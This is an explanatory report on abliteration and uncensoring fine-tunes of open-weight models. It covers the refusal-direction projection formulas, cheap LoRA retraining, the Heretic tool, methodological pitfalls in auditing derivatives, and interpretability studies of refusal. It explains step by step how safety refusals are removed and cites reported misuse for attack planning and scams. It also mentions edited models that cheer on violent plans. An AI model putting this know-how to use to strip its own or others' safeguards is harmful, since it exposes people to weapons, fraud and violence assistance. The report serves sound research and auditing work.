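# What abliterated and uncensored open-weight models show about removing some safety restrictions and not others

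## How refusals are removed from open-weight models

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can run and alter it. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Developers train nearly all of these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or malware. Since 2023, people outside the laboratories have published altered versions that no longer refuse, mostly under the names "uncensored" and "abliterated". In this report, "derivative" refers to an altered version and "original" to the model as its developer released it.

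Comparing a model with a version whose refusals have been removed tests whether refusal is separable from the rest of the model. It is separable if nothing else changes, but not if honesty, skill or moral judgement is lost too. If someone can remove one class of restriction while the others keep working (selective removal), refusal must have some internal structure that follows those classes. How much a comparison proves depends a good deal on how the maker removed the refusals.

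### How a model comes to refuse, and why others can undo it

A language model starts as a base model, a network trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It continues text rather than answering questions, and it does not consistently refuse requests. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a much smaller set of chosen examples. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) describes safety training as several rounds of fine-tuning on both malicious and benign requests, until the model refuses the malicious ones and follows the benign ones.

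A model can also learn refusals from another model's answers. Hartford, who made several early derivatives, explains in his blog post *Uncensored Models* that many open chat models of the time were trained on questions and answers collected from ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals, so the models learned when to refuse and even how to word it.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can still screen requests, close accounts and correct the model after training. It gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Developers add refusals through further training, and anyone who has the weights can train the model again to remove them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI systems, collects results on how little training this takes. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that even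 benign training data weakened a model's refusals, so someone who fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose may remove some of them by accident. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service, so closed models can have this weakness too, but public weights make the removal much easier and impossible to reverse.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) stress in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that a developer cannot recall a model that later turns out to be dangerous. Derivatives are just as hard to recall because other users copy and re-upload them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked 8,164 redistributions alongside 3,471 original uncensored repositories.

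### Abliteration

Abliteration edits a model's weights so that the model can no longer express one direction in its internal activations, called the refusal direction. The edit involves no training in the usual sense.

While a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, at each position in the text. Every layer reads this list and adds to its values, and researchers call the running list the residual stream. The list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some properties of the text correspond to directions in this space, and the further the arrow extends along one of these directions, the more strongly that property is present.

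To find the direction for refusal, the maker runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Dividing by the length of the result gives a vector of length one:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as being in English or being phrased as instructions, and leaves every difference between them in r, including any unrelated to refusing.

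The edit itself is a projection. If h is the model's activation vector at some point, the new vector is

h' = h − (h·r)r

The term h·r is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries of h and r and adding the results. It measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts that much of r from h. If h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, then h·r = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The formula subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from h, which leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h' with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so h' has no component along r.

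In two dimensions, removing one shortens the vector from about 2.24 to 1 and leaves half of the space unused. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so losing one is a much smaller change. But if the model also used that dimension for something else, it loses that function too. This is one source of collateral effects, which are any changes in a derivative's behaviour beyond the removal of refusals its maker intended.

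Labonne (2024), in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, describes two ways to apply the projection. One can leave the model file alone and subtract the component at every step while the model runs. Or one can build the projection into the weights, which makes the change permanent. Halloran gives the formula for the permanent version: a matrix W that writes into the residual stream becomes

W' = W − r rᵀW

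For any input x, the component of the edited output W'x along r is r·(Wx) − (r·r)(r·(Wx)), which is zero because r·r = 1. The maker can then publish the altered file, which behaves this way on any computer without extra code. Labonne notes that adding r to the activations can instead make a model refuse harmless requests.

Removing the refusal direction r from a matrix's output does not always keep it out of the residual stream. Some models, including Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1, rescale a module's output before adding it to the residual stream, with a separate scaling factor for each coordinate. Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and the edited matrix outputs (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. If the model then doubles the first coordinate, the result is (1.6, −0.6), which has a component of 0.48 along r. Young (2026) compares removal methods on older and newer releases in *Is Abliteration Getting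 Harder?* and points out that this rescaling leaves direction-based edits incomplete on four of the eight larger models in the study. If a derivative of such a model still refuses, the incomplete edit may be the cause, so the refusals are weak evidence about the nature of refusal.

Later methods modify this procedure. Some still remove a single direction but adjust it first. The direction r also contains part of the average activation on harmless requests, and *Projected Abliteration* (2025), a practitioner's post, proposes removing that part from r before the edit, on the grounds that ordinary helpful behaviour depends on it. Other methods project out several directions at once, because different kinds of harmful request may trigger refusal through different directions. Optimised edits compute a small weight change for each module instead of searching for directions. The change moves the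 outputs on harmful requests toward those on harmless ones while keeping the harmless outputs the same.

Young warns that the success of one family of edits does not prove the theory behind it. If removing four directions works better, for example, it does not follow that refusal has four parts. The families differ in the size of the change, what they optimise and how widely they search, so comparing them tests whole families of edits rather than theories of where refusal is located in the model.

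### Uncensoring fine-tunes

An uncensoring fine-tune reaches the same end by training. Its maker trains a model on examples that contain compliance and no refusals.

Hartford removed refusals from the training data rather than from a finished model. He took the instruction set behind WizardLM, one of the chat models that had learned from ChatGPT, deleted as many refusals and biased answers as he could identify, and trained the base model on the remainder using WizardLM's own procedure. The result is a separate model trained like WizardLM, but with few or no refusals in its instruction data. A reader asked in the comments how anyone could identify bias automatically, and whether the result would simply have Hartford's bias in place of the old one. Because the filter also removed answers identified as biased, a difference in moral tone between the two models could come from those deletions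 as easily as from the deleted refusals.

The alternative is to train the finished chat model to stop refusing. Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat, Meta's chat models of 2023, using artificial examples of harmful instructions followed by compliant answers. They did it cheaply with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W, which ordinary training would adjust in full, and learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, thin matrices of width ten reduce the count of trained numbers from a million to 20,000. The whole job, including the artificial data, cost less than $200 and needed one graphics processor, even for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters. Of 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 744 and the retrained model refused 5.

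In that experiment, training on some kinds of compliance spread to a kind that the training data lacked. The 783 requests fell into seven categories of misuse, and a further 103 concerned copyright, which the training examples had not covered. The derivative complied with most of the copyright requests too, but refused them at a much higher rate than requests in the other categories. Lermen and colleagues give a refusal rate of 1.9% with copyright included, which implies about a dozen refusals among the 103 copyright requests.

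Abliteration changes the weights in a similar way to low-rank fine-tuning. The term it subtracts, r(rᵀW), is the product of a single column and a single row, so the change has rank one, the lowest possible. The maker computes this term from the model's own activations, whereas fine-tuning learns its changes from text that also carries a style, a set of facts, a tone towards the user and, in some cases, a good deal of harmful content. When a fine-tuned derivative is less truthful or less decent than its original, the cause may therefore be the loss of refusal, the training data, or both.

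### From filtered data to automated tools

Hartford's undated post cites an article of 8 May 2023, so it is no older than that. He adapted a script from people who had already uncensored Vicuna, another chat model of the period. Work by Lermen and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues followed in the same year. These models are now several generations old, but they established filtering and cheap retraining as ways to remove refusals.

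Abliteration dates from 2024. Arditi and other interpretability researchers found the refusal direction and tested it on 13 chat models. A developer who goes by FailSpy adapted their code and published a collection of edited models, and in June 2024 Labonne explained the procedure to a wide audience in the post mentioned above. He observed that the edit reduced his model's benchmark performance somewhat, and that further training recovered most of the loss. He took the ease of the edit as a sign that safety fine-tuning is fragile. He also noted that the technique can change behaviors other than refusal, as when FailSpy used it to make a model talk in a melancholic way.

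Automated tools now try out candidate directions and check the results, which makers previously had to do themselves. The best known, Heretic, tests many versions of the edit and looks for those that produce few refusals on harmful requests and little change on harmless ones. To gauge the change, it uses KL divergence, a measure of how far the edited model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original's. A user gives the program two lines of instructions and may wait only a few minutes, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR-produced report from WXXI News. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job once required a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and can now be done on a laptop costing about $400. By May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up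 from about 600 in 2024. Heretic's version 2.0 uses optimised edits by default instead of directions, Young reports.

The makers give both practical and political reasons for removing refusals. Hartford wanted models that would help with a novel full of cruel characters, and argued that software on his own computer should do what he asks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, objects to a very small set of companies deciding what is acceptable. Schwartz is not enthusiastic about models without guardrails but grants that they are useful in security research. WXXI News also reports that a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" model, and that a cybercrime forum user recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls.

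### One switch, separate rules, or a switch apart from ethics

One of Hartford's reasons rests on a claim about how models work. He argues for "composable alignment", in which each community starts from a model without restrictions and adds its own alignment. This requires that restrictions can be added and removed without disturbing the underlying model. Whether they can depends on what refusal is, and there are three main candidates.

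A single mechanism may control all of a model's refusals, and the signal that triggers it may be the same one that marks a request as harmful. The training data give some reason to expect this. A commenter under *Projected Abliteration*, who was building an automated removal tool, pointed out that instruction training contains exactly two kinds of example, harmless prompts with compliant responses and harmful prompts with refusals, and argued that refusing and failing to comply are therefore the same thing for the model. The same reasoning applies to harm, since nothing in such data separates "this is harmful" from "I decline". If this is right, selective removal should fail, and a derivative should lose its refusals in every class together, including its over-refusals, the refusals of harmless requests. Its moral judgement should also suffer, so that it stops attaching warnings and its answers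 to plain questions about right and wrong drift from the original model's.

On another view, refusal is a collection of separate rules, such as one for weapons, one for sexual content and one for copyright, each with its own trigger. Developers write their policies that way, but training may not store them that way. If this view is right, an edit computed from requests about weapons should leave refusals about sexual content intact. Residual refusal, the share of harmful test requests that a derivative still refuses, should be concentrated in the classes that the maker's examples missed. Selective removal should be feasible and perhaps easy. The view makes no definite prediction about moral judgement.

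Refusal may instead depend on a single switch that is separate from the model's ethical understanding. A base model learns from a great deal of writing about crime, medicine, law and morals before anyone trains it to refuse, so its representation of harm may plausibly come from that writing, with refusal training only attaching a response to it. A derivative should then lose all its refusals together, as it would if the switch and the harm signal were the same, but it should still describe a dangerous request as dangerous and judge moral cases much as the original does. Using the switch to remove only some refusals should fail here too, because the same switch controls every class of refusal.

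Anecdotes so far conflict on whether removing a model's refusals also removes its sense of harm. *Projected Abliteration* reports that an edited Gemma 3 complied with harmful test prompts but still added disclaimers and safety advice, which is consistent with the two being separate. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre that studies these models, told NPR about abliterated models with a "bubbly persona" that congratulate the user on a violent plan. Those look more like models that lost their sense of harm along with their refusals. Neither account measures this effect, and different models and different edits could explain the contrast.

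Refusal rates alone cannot settle the matter, because the two single-switch views agree about refusals and differ only on what else changes. Refusal rates also don't cleanly rule out separate rules, because the usual refusal direction is an average over many kinds of harmful request. A model might have two independent rules, one signalling along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1). Mixing both kinds of request gives an r halfway between them, roughly (0.71, 0.71). Projecting that out of (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), so the first rule's signal drops by half, and by symmetry so does the second's. If half a signal is too weak to cause a refusal, both rules stop working at once and the model looks as though it had one switch. If half a signal is sometimes strong enough, some refusals survive. But surviving refusals have other possible causes, including the rescaling problem described above and, as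 Young adds, later layers that partly compensate for the edit. A sharper test is to compute the direction from one class of request alone and then check all the others.

Losses of ability also need careful interpretation. *Ablating Safety* (2026), a study of refusal removal for security work, sets out in advance which conclusion each pattern of results permits. If refusals drop and task success is unchanged, the results show only that refusals dropped. If competence also falls, refusal and competence may be entangled, but any clumsy change to the weights can do damage. The study's control is to remove a random direction. If that has the same effect as removing the refusal direction r, the damage is non-specific and isn't evidence that competence depended on refusal.

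## Comparing a modified model with its original

Only someone who makes the edit can run a control such as the random direction in *Ablating Safety*. Researchers who compare published derivatives with their originals are studying natural experiments, in which someone else decided what to change.

A modified model and its original are unusually well matched for a natural experiment. They share an architecture and pretraining and, after abliteration, also share every weight that the edit did not change. If both answer the same prompts, the difference between their results is the combined effect of everything the maker did, including any changes unrelated to refusal.

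People who make modified models probably don't choose the originals at random. Young found public derivatives made by other people for nine of the ten originals in his study of removal methods, but none for OLMo-2-32B. If makers favour popular models, or models whose restrictions are easy to remove, their derivatives are weak evidence about open-weight models in general.

Makers also tend to publish the edits that worked. One of Young's edits, on Gemma-4-31B, left the model refusing at least as often as before. He kept it in his results, but a hobbyist would have little reason to upload it. Four of the eight public derivatives he tested refused less than his best edits to the same originals. Selective publishing could explain that pattern, but so could longer searches or a willingness to change the model more. These four had changed more from their originals.

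The makers' own figures deserve particular caution. The page for one Qwen derivative, by the account heretic-org, reports 0 refusals on 100 test requests. Young ran the same method twice with the same default settings and got 59 and 63 refusals. He did not rerun the exact version of the edit behind the claim, so he has not refuted it. But the tool keeps the version that scores best on a fixed set of requests and reports its score on those same requests, which inflates the score. When Young tested on new requests, the method that had looked best came first in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

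Finally, makers often change more than refusal. Abliteration avoids the side effects of new training data, but saving and republishing a model can also alter it. Young's edited copies of one small Qwen model lacked 15 blocks of weights that were in the original file and stored 48 others less precisely. He notes that these differences alone shift the model's next-word probabilities, so the measured distance from the original is only partly due to the edit.

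Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making the derivatives themselves. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) applied one procedure with identical settings to ten original models. Six of these were versions of the same small model that differed in how their developers had built safety into the pretraining data. Researchers can use this design to test whether a kind of safety training survives a given edit, but not to find out what the derivatives people download are like. That requires testing the published files and checking everything around them.

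### Quantisation, chat templates and Fafuła's audit

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compares two modified models with their originals, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model predicted whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall each week for 18 weeks, with five attempts at each prediction. The two originals made all 10,800 of their predictions without refusing, so refusals by the originals can't explain any differences within a pair. Both modified models were more optimistic than their originals, but one stated higher confidence than its original and the other stated lower. Fafuła discarded two sets of data before reaching these results.

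The problem with the first set began with quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Developers usually publish weights in 16 bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a quantiser, the program that does the conversion, typically divides the weights into blocks, picks a scale for each block and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3, but if they are 0.08 apart, it becomes 0.32. One such error hardly matters, but across billions of weights, two quantisers can turn identical originals into measurably different models.

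Fafuła's pilot study compared 4-bit versions of the original and the derivative that different quantisers had produced. The pair's other defects were a spliced-in router (the component that decides which parts of the network handle each piece of text) and a locally patched chat template. The pilot appeared to show an "excision of doubt", meaning that the derivative no longer gave the low confidence ratings that the original sometimes gave.

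He then rebuilt the comparison using the developers' own 16-bit releases and 16-bit derivatives by a single maker, huihui-ai. The rebuilt study did not reproduce the pilot's finding. The abliterated Gemma now reported slightly lower confidence than its original, and the only change in the same direction as the pilot was a drop in words of doubt in the models' written self-criticism. Answers were also much more consistent. In the pilot, 45% of cases produced conflicting predictions across five attempts, compared with 5% to 9% for every model in the rebuilt study.

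Fafuła concludes that a study which ignores quantisation may measure the effects of quantisation instead of the edit. The warning is sound, but his own correction does not isolate the quantiser, because the rebuilt study also dropped the spliced router and the patched template, and he attributes part of the pilot's instability to a more complex prompt. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) separately reports abrupt transitions in refusal as precision falls from 16 bits to 4 and 3. It quantised the stored intermediate results that a model reuses while generating text, not the weights, so it only indirectly supports the concern about quantised derivatives.

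The second discarded set came from an outdated chat template. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in which special markers show where the system's instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin and end. The chat template is a small script, distributed with the weights, that assembles this text. Developers train the model on one exact layout, and a different layout can change its behaviour even when the words are the same. Someone who copies, edits and republishes a model can easily include an old template that the developer has since corrected.

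Fafuła caught the problem by checking the contents of the files as well as their names. For all four models, he computed a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, of every weight file, configuration file, tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model reads) and chat template, then compared the hashes within each pair. He used the unit counts that the server had logged for each request to check that the text each model received matched, unit for unit. Both models in a pair ran on the same software with the same settings and the same frozen prompt. He also confirmed that the models were labeled correctly by sending them a handful of sensitive requests. The originals refused nearly all of these, and the derivatives refused between none and 17%.

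The Qwen pair passed. The derivative's template was written differently from the original's but produced identical text, and the counts matched in all 1,080 combinations of stock and week. The Gemma pair failed because its derivative came with an older template that mishandled structured messages. The model had received its instructions as printed code, wrapped in brackets and with line breaks written as symbols. Fafuła discarded that run and collected all of the model's answers again, using the original's template and leaving the weights unchanged.

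Fafuła's preregistered plan was to extend the study from 20 large companies to 40 medium-sized ones only if the first stage showed an effect. He decided to extend it based on the garbled data from the discarded run. The effect was larger in the clean rerun, so the decision stood.

This audit rules out explanations based on the files around the edit, but not those based on the edit itself, because huihui-ai has not fully published its procedure. If huihui-ai did more than remove refusals, the effects would look like effects of abliteration in Fafuła's results. Comparing the two pairs would not expose this, because huihui-ai made the modified model in both. Fafuła says the obvious next test is to use a second maker.

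Comparisons of models' internal activations also need matched templates, but matching the templates is not enough. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, looked for the refusal direction in the changes that alignment training makes to a model's activations. Even with the template controlled, the main direction of change was not very similar to the refusal direction (cosine similarities of 0.18 to 0.39, where 1 means identical), because a shift common to all prompts dominated it. Subtracting that shift raised the similarity to 0.77 for a Llama model and 0.86 for a Gemma model, but only to 0.50 for a Qwen model. Comparisons of behaviour also need to account for changes common to all prompts. If a derivative answers harmful requests more bluntly than its original, the researcher has to check whether it also answers harmless ones more bluntly.

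### Keywords, judge models and people

The simplest way to measure how often a modified model still refuses is to search each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Heretic, the automated removal tool, does this to decide which version of an edit to keep. The alternative is a judge model, which reads the whole exchange and labels it. Young used WildGuard, an openly available judge that labels both refusals and harmful responses, and compared its labels with the results of Heretic's keyword list on the same responses to 972 harmful requests.

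He measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. On the ten originals, the keyword list flagged 82.8% of responses as refusals and WildGuard flagged 80.2%. Two raters with those rates would agree about 70% of the time by chance. The keyword list and WildGuard agreed about 92% of the time, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.73. In the main set of edited models, observed agreement fell to about 72%, chance agreement to about 53%, and kappa to 0.40.

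Kappa fell because the keyword list and WildGuard disagreed more often after the edit. Kappa can also fall when one label becomes rare, but here the original models refused most requests and the edited ones gave a more even mix of responses.

On the eight derivatives published by other people, kappa between the keyword list and WildGuard was only 0.18. The keyword list flagged 22.9% of responses as refusals and WildGuard flagged 6.4%. WildGuard classified more than four in five of the keyword hits as non-refusals. The rarity of refusals lowers kappa here, but the gap between the two rates is large in itself. Anyone who relied on matching keywords anywhere in the full response would have concluded that these derivatives still refused more than a fifth of harmful requests.

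Young traces much of the disagreement to disclaimers that appear late in long answers. When he applied the keyword list only to the opening of each response, which is all that Heretic reads, the average gap across his edited models shrank from 8.4 percentage points to 0.5. Errors in opposite directions largely offset each other in that average, and the two measures still differed by an average of 7 points per model. Young had expected keywords to miss refusals overall, but they did not. They did in an unreviewed practitioner report that he cites, where keyword matching counted 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests and a judge model counted more than 33.

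None of this proves that WildGuard's labels are correct. Nobody had validated it against human labels on edited models, and Young did no human check. WildGuard's labels closely matched those of a second judge model (kappa 0.82), but both models could make the same mistakes. WildGuard and the OLMo models also have the same developer, and OLMo's training data include about 50,000 prompts from the collection used to train WildGuard.

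Other studies have compared automatic labels with human labels, but most do not report that any of the models were edited. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, sampled responses from 32 models. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, labelled responses to harmful instructions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, used XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Agnihotri and colleagues had people label 200 responses, half of them from abliterated models.

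| Study | Responses compared | Keywords against people | Best judge model against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 200 | kappa 0.54 | kappa 0.80 |
| Yang and colleagues | 50 | 68% correct | 86% correct |
| Joad and colleagues | 401 | kappa 0.80 | kappa 0.93 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | 200 | correlation 0.75 | correlation 0.98 |

The judge model did better in every row, but the rows use different measures and can't be compared with one another. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the number of refusals per model, based on ten prompts. A judge could mislabel individual responses and still score well. They also chose ChatGPT-5 as their judge because it matched human judgments best, and some smaller judges did worse than the keyword list.

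Keyword matching can miss refusals or count too many. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the phrase list caught only 36% of the refusals, presumably because many were worded in ways it did not cover, but it raised no false alarms. Agnihotri and colleagues found that their list overcounted refusals because it flagged standard disclaimers inside helpful answers. Small judge models often missed refusals that were indirect or came with partial help.

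People also find mixed answers hard to classify. Joad and colleagues computed their kappa of 0.93 only on responses where all three human labellers agreed. The labellers split on about 11% of responses, including one in which the model declined to give specific pest-control advice about bed bugs and then offered general information. WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time with those responses included and 96.3% without them. The edited Gemma 3 that complied but kept its disclaimers suggests that removing refusals produces more partial refusals. If so, a judge's accuracy on original models will overstate its accuracy on modified ones. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), an earlier study by Young, checked its keyword counts against a classifier with a separate label for disclaimers. A separate label seems to suit edited models better than a forced choice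 between refusal and compliance, but the study had no human labels to test the classifier against.

Even a perfect refusal count would not measure how many responses were harmful. A separate classifier judged 75.1% of the responses from Young's main set of edited models that WildGuard did not label as refusals to be harmful. Many responses reached the length limit before they finished, so that classifier often judged only the first part.

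### The same edit with a different random seed

Automated removal tools begin with randomly chosen versions of an edit, and a number called the seed determines those choices. Young repeated all ten searches on his two smallest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B, with a second seed. Residual refusal changed in every case, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. With the first seed, an optimised edit left 14.2 points more refusal in the newer model than in the older one, but this difference disappeared with the second seed.

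From these repeats, Young estimates a standard deviation of 9.2 points for a single run. The difference between two independently edited models has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 13 points, so a gap of less than about 26 points could plausibly be luck. Only 5 of his 16 comparisons between newer and older large models showed a larger gap. The 9.2-point estimate comes from small models and may not carry over to the larger ones, which he edited with one seed each. Three of the repeats also changed a processing setting, and leaving them out lowers the estimate to 7.2 points.

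In Young's 2025 study, 16 refusals on 100 requests gave a 95% interval of about 10% to 24% for one finished model's refusal rate. Testing more requests would narrow that interval, but wouldn't show how different the model might have been if the maker had run the tool again.

The seed therefore matters more for some claims than for others. The weights of a published derivative are fixed, so a researcher can describe its behaviour without knowing what another run would have produced. But a claim that a method damages honesty, or that a new model resists removal, also covers derivatives nobody has made yet, so one example is weak evidence for it. Broad differences between methods held up better in Young's repeats, where the choice of method accounted for about 90% of the variation in residual refusal within each of the two small models.

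### Checking a claim about a derivative

For people who run audits, Young proposes at least two seeds, two kinds of edit, requests from more than one source and two judge models. He would also have people label about 100 responses on which the automatic measures disagree and 50 on which they agree, the second group to catch errors that the measures share. Few published claims about derivatives come with that much evidence, but a reader can still check four things:

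- The original and the derivative ran at the same precision and with the same chat template. A 4-bit download compared with a developer's 16-bit release does not qualify.
- A general claim about a method or a model rests on derivatives from several makers or several seeds.
- A judge model labelled the responses as well as a keyword list, preferably with people checking a sample from the edited model.
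- The study scored harmful compliance separately from non-refusal.

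## Evidence from inside the models on what refusal depends on

Refusal counts cannot show whether a model's refusal is separate from its representation of harm. Interpretability researchers, who study how a network computes its answers, test this more directly by changing part of a model's activations and observing which behaviours change.

### Stopping and starting refusal with one direction

The main evidence that refusal depends on a single direction inside the model comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) experimented on 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate for the refusal direction r at every layer and every position in the chat template after the user's instruction. They then tested the candidates on new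 instructions and kept the one that best stopped refusal when removed and best caused it when added, with little other change in behaviour.

Removing the chosen vector tests whether it is necessary for refusal. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing once it was removed. Adding the vector tests whether it is enough to cause refusal, and the models began to refuse harmless instructions. For example, one Gemma model, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

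In the yoga reply, the model refuses and also makes a false judgement of danger. The method cannot separate the two because the harmful instructions are also the ones the models refuse.

The edit also worked much better on some models than on others. Arditi and colleagues tested the permanent version on another 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Qwen 7B produced the harmful behaviour for 79% of requests with its prompt and 75% without it. Llama-2 7B did so for 23% with its prompt and 80% without it, and Llama-2 70B for 4% and 63%. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further analysis suggested that this difference in wording does not fully explain the results.

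Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. That claim is about control, and it doesn't imply that refusal has only one internal component. Suppose three signals with strengths 3, 2 and 2 add up inside a model, and the model refuses when the total reaches 6. Removing any one of them lowers the total to 5 or less, which stops the refusal. Adding 6 to any one of them makes the model refuse a harmless request. All three signals therefore pass both of the tests that Arditi and colleagues used.

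### How many directions work, and how many are needed

If refusal were built like this, there should be several different directions that each stop it when removed. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started from a random vector, rather than averaging activations, and adjusted it repeatedly until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left the answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

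They then searched for whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone with N dimensions contains every direction of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length one. If b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0), the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is in the cone and (0.6, −0.8, 0) is not. In a refusal cone, removing any single direction should stop refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from each cone they found and tested them one at a time. Every model they tested had working cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

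Two perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism, because the layers of a network mix their inputs and removing one direction early on can weaken the other later. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this between the usual refusal direction and a perpendicular one. They therefore looked for pairs that meet a stricter condition called representational independence, which requires that removing either direction doesn't change how strongly the other is present in the activations at any layer. Several directions met this condition and still stopped more refusals than a random direction, though each additional one was less effective than the last.

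Their best evidence that refusal depends on several components comes from removing these independent directions together. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them stopped more refusals, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the usual refusal direction did. Removing several directions of the usual kind, computed at different layers, did not produce this gain. If the independent directions all reflected one component, removing more after the first should have had little further effect.

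The search may have missed mechanisms that differ more. Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction toward the same target answers, which they generated by removing or adding the usual refusal direction, and they acknowledge that this may limit what the search can find. A search that selects directions for their effect on refusal can also find ones that the model rarely uses. To check this for one direction, they optimised text to suppress it when appended to a harmful request. The text bypassed refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did, so text input can at least affect that direction.

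Someone removing refusals needs to know how many directions are required, but a cone shows only how many work. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably produces and suppresses it, with further directions adding little. In tests of one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one direction did nearly as well as five for refusals of harmful requests. The three methods tried for computing that direction gave different vectors. All three vectors had similar effects on Qwen, as did two of the three on Llama.

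Wang and colleagues' result is compatible with the cones, because several directions can each be enough on their own. Young likewise argues that finding refusal in several dimensions does not establish that a maker has to remove several. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports a similar result from a different task, removing the refusal component from vectors meant to steer other behaviours. Removing one refusal direction preserved the intended effects best, and removing more damaged them without a proportional gain in safety.

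Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to harm by giving the models harmless questions with an instruction to refuse everything. Removing as many as five directions failed to stop these refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it made many answers incoherent. The method may explain part of this failure, because they computed these directions from completed answers and the safety directions from requests alone. But removing the safety directions also had little effect on the instructed refusals. A model that has lost its safety refusals can apparently still refuse when told to. This could partly explain why Llama-2's system prompt protected it so well from the edit by Arditi and colleagues.

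Refusals for reasons other than harm also survive the removal of a safety direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that refusals of harmful requests fell sharply after this removal, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories such as incomplete questions and tasks they could not perform. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to harm. In a matched pair of prompts, adding the direction specific to missing knowledge made the model talk more about what it did not know, while adding the safety direction made it talk more about safety. One pair is only an illustration, but it suggests that the directions affect the reason a model gives as well as whether it refuses.

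There is good evidence that one edit removes most safety refusals in many chat models, with exceptions such as Llama-2 under its system prompt. But refusal probably has more than one component, even among safety refusals alone, and the evidence for this is stronger when other kinds of refusal are included. For selective removal, it matters whether these components match the classes of request people care about, such as weapons and copyright. Finding a cone of refusal directions doesn't show that they do, because the directions could just as easily correspond to the wording of a reply or the stage of processing.

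### Recognising harm and declining to help

Several experiments do show a division between recognising that a request is harmful and declining it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the chat template's markers that follow it. At the first position, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the second, by whether the model refused. The two groupings usually agree, because models refuse most harmful requests, but they differ when a model refuses a harmless request or accepts a harmful one.

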